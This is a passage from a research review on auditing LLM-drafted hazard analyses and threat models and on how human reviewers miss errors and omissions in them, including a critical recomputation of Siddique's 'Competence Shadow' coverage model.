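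*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) covers the most recent models in these studies. It describes an STPA tool tested with models from five vendors, including Claude Opus 4.8. The paper reports that such tools, when unrestricted, typically cite safety standards that do not apply or do not exist, and write constraints too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". Adding 21 written principles to the prompt raised the average safety score by 79% on 20 test items designed to provoke bad output, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference. Two companies using the same model with different prompts could therefore give their reviewers drafts of quite different quality.

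### Counting what a draft leaves out

Counting the entries missing from a threat list requires a list of what should be there. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) used the published lists of weaknesses for two deliberately insecure applications built for security training. These were AzureGoat, a cloud application with seven known weaknesses, and VulnBank, a banking application with 63.

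The researchers gave diagrams and descriptions of both applications to two threat-modelling tools. One was their own ThreMoLIA, which runs on GPT-5. The other was Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which derives threats from a fixed library. Neither tool received the list of weaknesses. An expert then marked a weakness as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

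| Draft | AzureGoat: covered, of 7 | VulnBank: covered, of 63 | VulnBank: missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool | 4 | 35 | 28 |
| ThreMoLIA, basic input | 7 | 46 | 17 |
| ThreMoLIA, some project documentation | not tested | 54 | 9 |
| ThreMoLIA, more project documentation | not tested | 52 | 11 |
| The last two drafts merged | not tested | 58 | 5 |

The LLM drafts were clearly better than the rule-based ones, but each VulnBank draft still missed between 5 and 17 known weaknesses, which a reviewer would have to find. Some documentation improved coverage a great deal, but adding more reduced it slightly.

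The gaps in the LLM drafts are also harder to predict than those of the rule-based tool. Microsoft's tool missed all ten weaknesses in VulnBank's AI customer support, so its users can learn to look for that kind of threat themselves. The figures for the two ThreMoLIA drafts with documentation imply that they differed on ten weaknesses, with six covered only by the first and four only by the second. A reviewer who knew what the first draft missed would therefore have known only some of what the second missed.

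Merging the two drafts still left out five weaknesses, compared with the one or two expected if each draft's omissions were independent (9 × 11 ÷ 63 ≈ 1.6). Agreement between two drafts from the same model is therefore weak evidence that nothing is missing.

The scoring was generous. A broadly worded threat could cover several weaknesses, and Adamov and colleagues did not count irrelevant threats, so these did not lower the tool's score. They renamed both applications in case GPT-5 had seen them in training, but the model could still have recognised the designs. The weaknesses of a practice banking application are also better documented than the hazards of a new medical device, so coverage in a hazard analysis could well be lower.

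*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat lists, produced by six LLM tools for two systems using biometric authentication, with four baselines representing the work of human novices and experts. The LLM lists somewhat resembled the baselines but performed poorly against them, especially on expert-level threats. Software matched the threats by similarity of meaning, so it may have counted some differently worded threats as missing.

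Both results can be right. Trainers choose the weaknesses in a practice application because they are instructive and usually well known, while experts also raise threats that depend on how a particular system works. If LLM drafts cover the well-known weaknesses well and the system-specific threats badly, a junior reviewer would also miss most of the entries they omit. The effect of the pump's height, omitted from the insulin pump draft, would be an example.

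The tool that Tetteh and colleagues built creates a row for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action, and the model must either fill in the row or explain why it does not apply. This prevents the model from skipping a combination, but an LLM also draws up the list of controllers and commands. If it leaves out the person who changes the pump's battery, the table will have no rows about that person and will still look complete.

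Better models seem to leave out less. When the tool analysed its own design, a pair of models including Opus 4.8 recovered 18 of the 21 principles for drafting and all eight for managing the tool. A weaker pair recovered 12 and three. The counts came from searching the text for set patterns, which can show that a draft mentions a topic but not that it handles it correctly. Tetteh and colleagues also report that an earlier jump to full coverage disappeared when they repeated the test under fixed settings, so a single good run is weak evidence of better coverage.

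### Ratings and categories

A small rating error can substantially change how failures rank in an FMEA. Engineers commonly give each failure three scores from 1 to 10 and rank the failures by the product. Changing one score from 3 to 4 raises the product by a third, which can move a failure well up the list.

In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams had ChatGPT 3.5 write risk assessment tables in November 2023. They chose six types of consumer product with a history of recalls, including window blinds, fire extinguishers and bath toys, and asked product safety professionals to judge the tables. ChatGPT was better at suggesting possible failures and remedies than at the rest of the assessment. The professionals found errors, inconsistencies, and advice that was too generic and occasionally outlandish. Siddique reads the study as evidence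 that LLMs are adequate at identifying hazards but struggle with numerical risk assessment.

*Clever Hans in the Loop?* (Iyenghar, 2025) seems at first to offer strong evidence on the other side. ChatGPT analysed four kinds of machine, including motorised gates and printing presses, under ISO 12100, the international standard for machinery risk assessment. The analyst rates injury as slight or serious, exposure as rare or frequent, and escape as possible or nearly impossible, and a chart converts these ratings into one of five levels of required protection. ChatGPT's analyses eventually agreed completely with the published answers for all four.

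But that agreement came after rounds of feedback from an expert, so it reflects the combined work of the expert and ChatGPT. An expert who keeps correcting a draft until it is right will reach full agreement however bad the first version was. The number of corrections would be a better measure of the first version's quality. The result does show that a knowledgeable person who reviews a draft deliberately can correct it, at least for familiar machines.

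A threat list also attaches a category to each threat, and a wrong category can send the threat to the wrong countermeasure. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) used eight small open models, in 52 configurations, to sort six known threats to 5G mobile networks into the STRIDE categories. The larger models generally did better, but not consistently enough to be reliable, and extra training on security or telecommunications texts did not dependably help. Some answers contained labels outside the six categories, or explanations that contradicted the label. These models are much weaker than the leading ones, so the result matters mainly to companies that run a small model on their own computers to keep their designs private.

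Experts often disagree about ratings too. In *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025), three security analysts accepted or rejected LLM outputs from several stages of investigating an attack. They disagreed more on tasks such as scoring severity and reconstructing events. An audit with one judge would have produced a single error rate that hid this disagreement.

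### What the audits leave open

The judges in these audits knew they were looking for faults. Diemert and Weber read every word twice, once separately and once together. The tool from Tetteh's group produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system, and at five minutes each, an engineer would need more than 15 hours to review 183. The audits establish how many errors an attentive expert could find, but experiments on reviewers are the only way to learn how many get through in ordinary work.

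The error counts also depend on whom the researchers asked. The two judges in the water heater study reached high agreement (0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but only after discussing their differences and revising their verdicts. They had disagreed over single words such as "primarily". Siddique argues that five experienced engineers given the same system will construct five different fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine to cause an accident), because they break the system down differently and work at different levels of detail. An LLM draft that differs from one expert's worksheet may be wrong, or it may resemble what another expert would have written.

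The lack of a complete reference list is the most serious limitation because it affects the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. Researchers usually treat an expert's analysis as the right answer, but experts leave things out too. In Iyenghar's study, ChatGPT suggested scenarios that the published answers did not contain. A strict comparison would have counted these as false entries, although some may have been real hazards. Incident records could help fill the gaps, but Siddique notes that companies usually keep them private because of liability and commercial secrecy.

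Shared test material is only beginning to appear. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) presented what it called the first structured STPA dataset. Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, point out that a model may have seen the answers to published examples in training. Raeisdanaei and colleagues, for example, tested GPT-4o on a case from the STPA Handbook, which has been public since 2018. A good result on such a case may not carry over to a product that nobody has written about.

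Exam-style tests avoid some of these problems. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* uses 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 laboratory scenarios, and concludes that the models it tested fall far short of the reliability that safe laboratory work requires. But multiple-choice questions list the right answer among the options, so they don't test whether a model can identify hazards unprompted, as the author of a hazard analysis must.

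Deliberately vulnerable applications are the best substitute so far for a complete list of threats. Checking a draft against their known weaknesses gives a minimum number of missing entries, since a draft that omits nine of them may also omit threats that nobody has recorded. Safety engineers could similarly check drafts against products whose hazards were revealed by accidents or recalls, provided the model's training data did not cover those hazards.

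Many audits also don't compare LLM drafts with human ones. *Beyond Words* (2024) describes earlier work in which a model trained specially for preliminary security risk analysis was faster and more proficient than six human experts. If engineers' first drafts contain as many errors as an LLM's, an audit of the LLM alone is no reason to prefer the engineers, and reviewers still have to catch the errors in either case.

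Gangopadhyay and colleagues reviewed 90 papers from 2023 to 2026 on LLMs in safety engineering, 26 of which discussed ideas without a full implementation. The recurring faults were missed rare hazards, generic or duplicate entries, unstated assumptions and weak remedies. The published evidence is old for a field that changes this quickly, and no audit found so far covers the strongest models of late 2026. Half of ChatGPT-4's entries needed correction, but the rate is probably far lower for those models.

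Reviewers can easily spot duplicates and invented standards, but it is hard to notice that a rare hazard has been left out. The visible errors also remind reviewers that the draft is fallible. If better models reduce these errors faster than they reduce omissions, reviewers will have fewer errors to catch but also fewer reminders to check for missing hazards.

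## How reviewing an LLM draft differs from using an alarm

A cockpit fire warning is one claim, and a pilot can check it against five other indicators. The LLM draft for the insulin pump contains 60 claims, three for each of 20 hazards: that the hazard applies to the pump, how severe it is, and how likely it is. Results from the alarm experiments apply to such a draft only if people check 60 written claims much as they check one signal.

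One advantage for the reviewer is that a hazard table remains available to study, whereas the events in the cockpit experiment soon passed. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws a similar contrast between older vigilance experiments, in which people watch for signals that soon vanish, and cancer screening, in which experts study an image until they choose to move on.

Most of the other differences should make errors harder to catch, though researchers have measured only some of these effects, mostly outside safety work.

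| Feature of an LLM draft | Likely effect on the catch rate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Many claims in one document | Lower | Argued; experiments cover only short answers |
| Fluent prose with reasons attached | Lower | Measured, mostly on lay people |
| Errors that vary with wording and model version | Either way | Argued |
| Ratings with no agreed answer | Lower | Measured only where the right score was fairly clear |
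| Slow, costly checks | Lower | Measured for simple aids, argued for hazard analysis |
| A full list that arrives before the reviewer's own search | Lower, mainly for missing entries | Measured for medical images, argued for hazard lists |
| The chance to question the model | Higher, if reviewers use it | Argued |

### Long, fluent answers

No experiment found so far has varied the number of hazards in a draft and counted the errors that reviewers catch. The nearest evidence concerns single answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people how likely answers from three older LLMs were to be right. People trusted an answer more when its explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.54 with long explanations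 and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is A".

Confident wording also raised trust. When Steyvers and colleagues selected explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The scores in the pump draft don't indicate confidence, so the wrong severity of 2 looks as certain as the correct scores around it.

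Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, came closer to measuring a catch rate. They gave 24 professionals, from fields such as finance and healthcare, 15 pieces of GPT-5 reasoning and planted a wrong conclusion in seven. The estimated catch rate was 25% for short answers, 54% for medium ones and 31% for long ones. Each length had only two or three wrong conclusions, so the higher rate for medium answers may reflect those particular questions. The low catch rate overall is harder to dismiss. People accepted roughly half to three-quarters of the wrong conclusions, even though the researchers had left the reasoning above them intact. The longest answer was 150 words, about the length of a few rows of a hazard table.

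In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from an LLM that was sometimes wrong. They agreed with its wrong answers 78% of the time when it gave no explanation and 83% of the time when it gave one. Agreement had little room to rise, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong unaided. Explanations had a much larger effect on whether people wanted to ask a follow-up question. After a wrong answer, the share who said they would ask one fell from 65% without an explanation to 28% with one.

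Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and people relied on those less. A reviewer of a hazard analysis can use the same clue only when the contradictory statements are close enough to compare. If one row gives a battery life of three days and a row four pages later assumes ten, each looks fine by itself.

Links to sources also helped. With links and no explanation, agreement with wrong answers fell from 78% to 68%, although people clicked a link only about 28% of the time. But Kim and colleagues checked that the linked pages were real and relevant, and found that they tended to be accurate. LLM drafts of hazard analyses have cited standards that do not exist. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) found that showing supporting passages raised trust more than other kinds of explanation, but only on factual or technical subjects. Hazard analysis is a technical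 subject, so an invented standard could raise a reviewer's trust in the entry it supposedly supports, unless the reviewer looked it up and found that it did not exist.

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that people who read about specific risks generally trusted LLMs less for health questions than people who saw a generic disclaimer, though the difference varied by task. The experiment measured trust and decision confidence, but a reviewer who trusts a whole draft a little less still has to find which lines are wrong.

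### Ratings and the cost of checking them

The closest test of whether reviewers catch wrong ratings comes from education. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The raters then saw an AI's scores and reasons, and recorded how far they agreed with each score. The AI's scores included 26 planted errors of at least two points. Raters objected to 44% of these errors and to 10% of the scores that were about right. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

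At those rates, a reviewer of the 40 ratings in the pump draft would catch about one of the two wrong ones and challenge about four sound ones. Raters also did not reliably act on the errors they noticed. They revised their own scores on 21% of the planted errors and 17% of the correct outputs. Leaving a score alone usually did little harm because they had scored every video before seeing the AI's opinion, but an engineer who doubts a drafted score and leaves it alone has accepted the draft's number.

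These conditions made errors easier to catch than they would be in a real review. Dong and colleagues told raters to verify the scores and not copy them. They also excluded eight planted errors on which the experts had no clear consensus or that took knowledge from outside the video to spot. Even so, the raters' independent scores agreed only moderately (0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect). When competent people disagree that much, an engineer can dismiss a strange score as normal variation.

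Many ratings in a hazard analysis need exactly the outside knowledge that this experiment excluded. To correct the likelihood of a blocked tube, the reviewer has to go through complaints about the previous pump, which could take an afternoon. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who weighs time spent checking a draft against the cost of letting an error through. In the model, checking pays only when the chance that the draft contains an error is greater than

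κ / (c − R)

where κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there, c is the cost of an error that escapes, and R is the cost of repairing one that the worker finds, all in minutes. If finding the error takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10 and missing it costs 600, the threshold is 0.85%. If finding it takes an hour, the threshold rises to about 10%, and the worker would be sensible to pass drafts unread even if one in eleven contained an error.

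A potentially fatal hazard makes c very large, which lowers the threshold again. But the engineer has to find the time to spend an afternoon with the complaint files, while the consequences of a missed error fall mostly on patients and on whoever investigates the accident.

### Starting from a finished list

An alarm interrupts a pilot who is already flying, whereas an LLM draft can reach an engineer before they have done any analysis of their own. Stein argues that people who start from a machine's account of a problem search less widely for alternatives.

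Experiments on breast images suggest that it helps to search an image before seeing the computer's marks. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), some people saw the marks as soon as the mammogram appeared, and others searched the image first. Those who searched first missed fewer cancers overall and raised no more false alarms. But an independent first judgement gives only some protection. Stein also cites studies in which clinicians reached a diagnosis, then consulted an automated aid, and in 6% to 11% of cases changed a right answer to a wrong one.

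Seeing the model's answer can do the most harm on the questions where human judgement is most needed. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes 122 questions that researchers passed to people because the AI had low confidence in its answers. The AI was wrong on 76 of them, and people who saw its outputs adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

Variation in errors between LLM drafts could help or hinder reviewers. The VulnBank audit showed that the gaps change from one draft to the next, so reviewers can't learn them as they could an alarm's blind spots. But people supervising the engine monitor caught far more failures when its reliability kept changing, so visible unpredictability may keep reviewers alert. A reviewer usually sees only one draft, though, and can't tell from it that a second would have listed different hazards.

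An engineer can ask an LLM, unlike an alarm, to justify a rating or look for more hazards. However, fluent explanations make people less inclined to ask, as the follow-up figures show. LLMs, too, are weak at noticing what is missing. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. The best one caught 71 and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors that every reviewer missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. An LLM's response to a challenge is also hard to interpret, because LLMs often change an answer when a user pushes back, whether or not it was wrong.

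### Does slow review protect the reviewer?

Nuclear safety reviews take months, and Stein argues that this reduces the risk in some ways and increases it in others. Reviewers have time to reason instead of reacting, several layers of review give each error more than one chance to be caught, and having to write down reasons forces people to engage with the evidence. But over months, reviewers get used to a tool that is nearly always right. They hand it the dense parts of the analysis, lose skills they no longer practise, and assume that someone else has checked.

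There is little evidence that time helps. Stein relies on experiments about risky choices, in which time pressure affected some decisions and not others, and concludes that time protects reviewers only if they use it to reason independently. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports a set of visual-search experiments in which neither forcing people to respond more slowly nor having them search in pairs helped them find rare targets. This is only weak evidence against Stein, because a few extra seconds at a screen are very different from a week with access to test reports.

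The paired searchers, like Skitka's cockpit crews, looked at the same display together. A regulator's reviewers work one after another and can have different expertise, which should help more than pairing. The benefit depends on what each reviewer reads. If the second reviewer starts from the first reviewer's lightly edited LLM draft, both may overlook the same gap.

Participants in Friedman's experiment had to write a brief explanation of every judgement, yet they still accepted most of the wrong conclusions in the short and long answers. The experiment had no group that wrote nothing, so it can't show whether writing helped a little. LLM drafts also weaken the safeguard of requiring written reasons in a way that an alarm cannot, because they arrive with the reasons already written. Stein warns that a review is only a formality if its record merely repeats the AI's reasoning.

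Most experiments are too short to test for the harm Stein fears. Kim's participants finished in a median of 15 minutes, and Skitka's students spent little more than an hour at the controls. These experiments show that complacency can appear in far less than a year, but not whether it levels off or gets worse by the thirtieth draft.

The best long-term evidence is about skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of doctors who had begun to use AI routinely during colonoscopies. Before they did, they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterward, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they performed without AI. The review treats this drop as only a warning sign, because a single before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other changes over the same period.

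Stein illustrates the organisational risks with a military case. In 2003, operators of the American Patriot missile system trusted its classification of two friendly aircraft as threats and shot them down, killing three people. A later analysis put much of the blame on training and culture. The case is a good example of how an institution can teach people not to question a machine, but the operators had only moments to decide. Stein acknowledges that direct evidence from AI-assisted regulatory review is still limited.

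### When errors become rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the original experiment, misses rose from 7% to 30% when Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

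Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets are rare. People's ability to tell targets from other items stayed about the same, but they wanted more evidence before saying that a target was there. This shift was large, at 1.8 standard deviations, though small studies may have inflated the figure. People may also give up the search sooner. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses to wandering attention. An engineer who has found nothing wrong in ten drafts could likewise let a slightly low severity rating pass, close the file early, or stop paying attention while reading.

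The effect may be weaker in a safety department than in the laboratory, because it is stronger when people learn after every trial whether they were right, and engineers seldom learn what they missed. Caruso and colleagues also describe sorting tasks in which people who got no feedback did the opposite, starting to count borderline cases as targets. Reviewers of excellent drafts might therefore start to flag trivial wording, which would look diligent but catch no important errors.

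The number of errors that survive review is the number in the drafts multiplied by the share reviewers miss, so it can fall even when reviewers catch a smaller share. In 10,000 of Wolfe's searches, the common condition would produce 5,000 targets and 350 misses, and the rare condition would produce 100 targets and 30 misses. The share missed rose about fourfold, from 7% to 30%, but there were fewer misses because targets were 50 times rarer. Similarly, if reviewers now miss half of all errors, a model that makes fewer than half as many would leave fewer errors in the final assessments even if nobody reviewed its drafts.

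Lijo reaches a similar result for a worker who checks exactly as much as is worthwhile. With the 0.85% threshold, this worker catches 92% of errors when one draft in ten contains one, 58% when one in 50 does, and 15% when one in 100 does. In all three cases, 0.85% of drafts still contain an error after review. Until the error rate falls below the threshold, better models save this worker time but don't improve the finished work. Below the threshold, the worker stops checking.

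The danger is greatest when a small improvement in a tool makes people much less careful. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 recruiters to judge job applications and told them how accurate their AI was. Those whose AI was right 85% of the time put in less effort and made less accurate decisions than those whose AI was right 75% of the time. The better AI made 15 errors per 100 applications instead of 25, so recruiters would cancel the gain by missing about 1.7 times as large a share of its errors. Recruiters with any AI still did better on average than those with none. However, *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research in which people relied more on better automation, but by less than its reliability justified. Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, list unwarranted rejection of LLM tools alongside over-reliance as a risk in safety-critical engineering.

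In hazard analysis the overall count can also hide a shift towards the errors that are hardest to find. Suppose a better model almost eliminates wrong lines but leaves out nearly as many hazards as before, and reviewers search less because the drafts look so good. With invented figures for a draft like the pump's:

| Average per draft | Current model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| False entries and wrong ratings | 3 | 0.3 |
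| Share of these caught | 60% | 40% |
| Missing entries | 3 | 2.8 |
| Share of these found | 20% | 10% |
| False entries and wrong ratings that survive | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Missing entries that survive | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Overall catch rate | 40% | 13% |

Total surviving errors fall from 3.6 to 2.7, so the company is right to prefer the better model, but slightly more real hazards go unrecorded. The visual-search results support only the part of this example about visible errors, because participants in those experiments never have to find something by thinking of it.

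### What the older experiments predict for the pump

We can firmly predict that some reviewers will leave in the false entry about electric shock during charging. The number is uncertain because physicians in the Swedish clinics corrected most of their software's errors, while more than half of the medical students acted on false prescribing alerts.

The severity of 2 for a repeated keystroke resembles the wrong scores given to radiologists. Even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the images with wrong scores wrong. Dong's video raters caught 41% of scores that were three points off, which is the size of this error if the right severity is 5. These results support a fairly firm prediction that many reviewers would accept the 2, but only a weak prediction that about two in five would catch it, because the radiologists and video raters had the evidence in front of them.

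Checking the likelihood of a blocked tube means searching a complaints file, which can take an afternoon. The older experiments didn't require anyone to spend that long checking one number, so they support only the general expectation that people check less when checking is harder.

A reviewer who fails to notice that pump height and a hot car are missing from the draft makes an omission error. These errors rose sharply with an aid in both the cockpit and the prescribing experiments, but those participants had to notice a gauge or recognise a known drug problem, whereas the reviewer has to think of the hazard unprompted. The prediction that a draft will make reviewers miss more hazards is therefore weak for both, and weaker for height. Few engineers would think of height even without a draft, so a draft that omits it can't cause many more misses. The effect could be larger for the hot car,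 because many engineers would think of it on their own but might stop looking when the list seems complete.

The older experiments can't be used to predict whether a reviewer would notice that the draft leaves out a stranger sending a dose command. Participants in those experiments worked on tasks that their training covered, but a safety engineer may know little about wireless security. An LLM would probably add this hazard if someone asked about attackers, but the reviewer would have to think of asking.

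## A mathematical model of reviewing an AI-drafted hazard list

In March 2026 Siddique published *The Competence Shadow*, an attempt to calculate how many hazards go unnoticed because a reviewer starts from an AI's list. The "shadow" is the hazards the reviewer would have thought of alone but misses after reading the draft. In Siddique's main example, an engineer who finds 85% of hazards alone reviews a draft that lists 65% of them, and the finished analysis covers 68%.

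That calculation is correct, but it depends on four numbers that nobody has measured in safety engineering. Some of the paper's other results contain errors or compare one person with three. No reply or corrected version found so far addresses these problems.

### Four ways a draft can narrow the search

Siddique measures quality, Q, as the share of all real hazards that end up in the final analysis. A person working alone finds a given hazard with probability q_h, and the AI's draft lists it with probability q_AI.

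Siddique then describes four ways the draft weakens the reviewer's search for hazards the draft omits, and gives each a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means it does not weaken the search.

| Mechanism | Symbol | Example value | Coverage if only this one disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| The draft frames the problem | α_frame | 0.8 | 69% |
| Checking entries uses up attention | β | 0.3 | 75% |
| The reviewer doubts extra findings | η_disagree | 0.7 | 69% |
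| Managers shorten the schedule | γ | 0.6 | 70% |

The draft's framing limits which failures the engineer thinks of. If the insulin pump draft is organised around the pump's components, the engineer may never consider how people travel with it. The value of 0.8 means that the engineer could still think of 80% of the possible failures.

The second number, β, is the share of review effort left to search for hazards that are not on the list. When β is 0.3, the engineer spends 70% of the effort checking the hazards already listed.

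Doubt occurs when the engineer thinks of the hot car but reasons that the AI would have listed it if it mattered. Siddique assumes that reviewers keep 70% of such findings.

The last number is for a case in which a manager sees a draft appear in minutes and cuts the time for analysis from 40 hours to 24. Siddique expects such cuts to recur because the finished document doesn't show what was lost.

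Multiplying the first three values gives 0.168, which Siddique calls the effective anchoring coefficient, α_eff. Including the shorter schedule gives about 0.10. This product, referred to here as retention (r), is the share of the person's normal ability to find omitted hazards that remains.

Compounding the four losses of 20%, 70%, 30% and 40% gives a total loss of 90%, while adding them gives an impossible 160%. Compounding therefore does less damage than adding the losses would suggest, not far more, as Siddique claims.

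### How a 65% draft becomes a 68% analysis

A hazard can reach the final document in two ways. Either the draft lists it, with probability q_AI, and the reviewer leaves it in. Or the draft omits it, with probability 1 − q_AI, and the reviewer finds it anyway, with probability r × q_h. Adding the two gives

Q = q_AI + (1 − q_AI) × r × q_h

With Siddique's values this is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85, or 0.68.

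Suppose there are 100 hazards, of which the engineer would find 85 working alone. The draft lists 65, including about 10 that the engineer would have missed. Of the 35 that the draft omits, the engineer would have found about 30 alone but finds only 3 as a reviewer. The 27 hazards lost outnumber the 10 gained, so coverage falls from 85 to 68.

If the reviewer only checked the listed entries, coverage would stay at 65%. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) shows formally that such a reviewer can't identify the missing items. An outside clue, such as knowing that there should be ten items, can reveal that something is missing but not what it is.

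Adding reviewers raises coverage slowly. For k reviewers, Siddique replaces r × q_h with 1 − (1 − r × q_h)^k, the chance that at least one of them finds the omitted hazard. Three reviewers bring coverage to 73%, and it would take ten to match one engineer working alone. These figures are optimistic because the formula treats the reviewers' misses as independent, although they all read the same draft.

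The same equation shows how good a draft must be to avoid a loss. Setting Q equal to q_h and solving for q_AI gives

q_AI = q_h × (1 − r) / (1 − r × q_h)

This comes to 0.764 / 0.914, or about 0.84, but Siddique's paper gives 0.74. At 74%, the formula gives a reviewed analysis that covers 76% of hazards, nine points fewer than the engineer finds alone. A company that relied on the published threshold would adopt drafts that, according to the model, will make its analyses worse.

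### Four ways to divide the work

Siddique compares four workflows and argues that the order in which people see each other's work matters more than the choice of AI tool. In the first, which Siddique calls serial dependency, the AI writes a draft and a person reviews it. Volvo's chain of prompts works this way.

In the second, people and the AI analyse the system separately, and a lead analyst merges the lists. In the third, people do all the safety reasoning while the AI handles formatting, templates and cross-references to standards. In the fourth, a person finishes an analysis and then asks the AI what is missing from it.

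| Workflow | Printed coverage | Recomputed coverage |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts, person reviews | 68% | 68% |
| Separate analyses, then merged | 88% | 88% with three people, 84% with one |
| Person analyses, AI formats | 84% | 84% |
| Person first, AI suggests additions | 90% | 90%, or 67% if the schedule is also cut by 40% |

For separate analyses, Siddique's formula is

Q = 1 − ρ × q_shared − (1 − ρ) × (1 − q_h)^k × (1 − q_AI)

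Here k is the number of people, ρ (0.3) is the weight given to blind spots that the people and the AI share, and q_shared (0.4) is the probability that a hazard falls into such a blind spot. The printed 88% is for three people, but Siddique compares it with the 85% that one person finds. With one person the formula gives 84%, so adding the AI's list would make the analysis slightly worse.

That can't be right, because the merged list contains everything the person found and so must cover at least 85%. The formula is wrong because it subtracts 12 points for shared blind spots without adjusting q_h, which already includes everything the person misses. If the AI found nothing, the formula would give 77.5% for a person who finds 85%. The true coverage for one person and the AI would be 85% if the AI added nothing new, and about 95% if their misses were unrelated.

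A fairer comparison has three people on each side. Three reviewers of the AI's draft reach 73%. Three analysts working separately still do better, at 88%, but three full analyses take far more work than three reviews.

For the workflow in which the AI only formats, Siddique uses

Q = q_h × (1 − ε × δ)

where ε (0.03) is the chance that some safety reasoning slips into the work given to the AI, and δ (0.5) is the share of hazards this affects. Coverage barely falls, and Siddique estimates that the supporting work takes 30% less time. If ε rises to 0.15, the formula gives 79%, slightly below the printed 80%.

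The formula for a person who goes first is

Q = q_h + (1 − q_h) × η_accept × (1 − ρ_rev) × q_AI

The person keeps every hazard they found alone, and the AI adds some of those they missed. The person accepts 70% of the AI's valid additions (η_accept = 0.7). The parameter ρ_rev, set to 0.3, is how much the person's list narrows the AI's search. These values give 90%, the highest printed figure.

But Siddique leaves γ out of this formula, despite also writing that a shortened schedule would affect the person's initial analysis. With the same 40% cut, the person finds 51% of hazards before turning to the AI, and final coverage is 67%, one percentage point below the workflow Siddique warns against. The ranking therefore depends on the assumption that managers cut the schedule only when the AI goes first.

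The result also depends on how time affects the search. Siddique assumes that 40% less time means 40% fewer hazards found, although people usually find the obvious hazards early. Lijo instead uses a curve from search theory in which people find fewer hazards in each further hour than in the one before. If an engineer finds 85% of hazards in the full time, the curve predicts 68% in 60% of that time. With the curve applied to both workflows, the person-first workflow finds 78% of hazards and the reviewed draft 71%. The person-first workflow regains its lead, but the gap is 7 percentage points instead of 22.

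Evidence from medical imaging doesn't settle how much the order matters. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of research on finding lung nodules in CT scans, found that AI raised detection both when radiologists read the scans before seeing its marks and when they saw the marks from the start. The review could not compare the two approaches directly.

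### How much of the search survives

Siddique describes the four mechanism values as illustrative and says the qualitative conclusions hold across a wide range of them. In the main example, where the draft covers 65% of hazards and an engineer working alone covers 85%, reviewing the draft lowers coverage whenever retention is below 0.67. Siddique uses 0.10, but experiments in other fields have produced values much closer to 0.67.

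In the cockpit experiment, students with the aid noticed 59% of the unannounced events, compared with 97% without it, a retention of about 0.61.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) made the same measurement with expert readers of mammograms in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. They gave 20 readers 60 sets of mammograms with marks from a detection program. They had chosen the films so that the program missed 20 of the 30 cancers in them. Another 19 readers saw the same films without the marks.

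When the program made no marks on a case with cancer, readers with the program caught 21% of the cancers and readers without it caught 46%, a retention of 0.46. When it marked the wrong place, readers with it caught 53% and readers without it caught 66%, a retention of 0.80. Excluding six cancers that were probably invisible on film raises the first retention to 0.61. The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, so differences between the groups may explain some of the gap.

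A recent study by Taib and colleagues found an effect in the same direction. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that radiologists caught 39% of the cancers that an AI had missed, compared with 71% when they read without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* says these are medians. Dividing 39% by 71% gives a retention of about 0.55.

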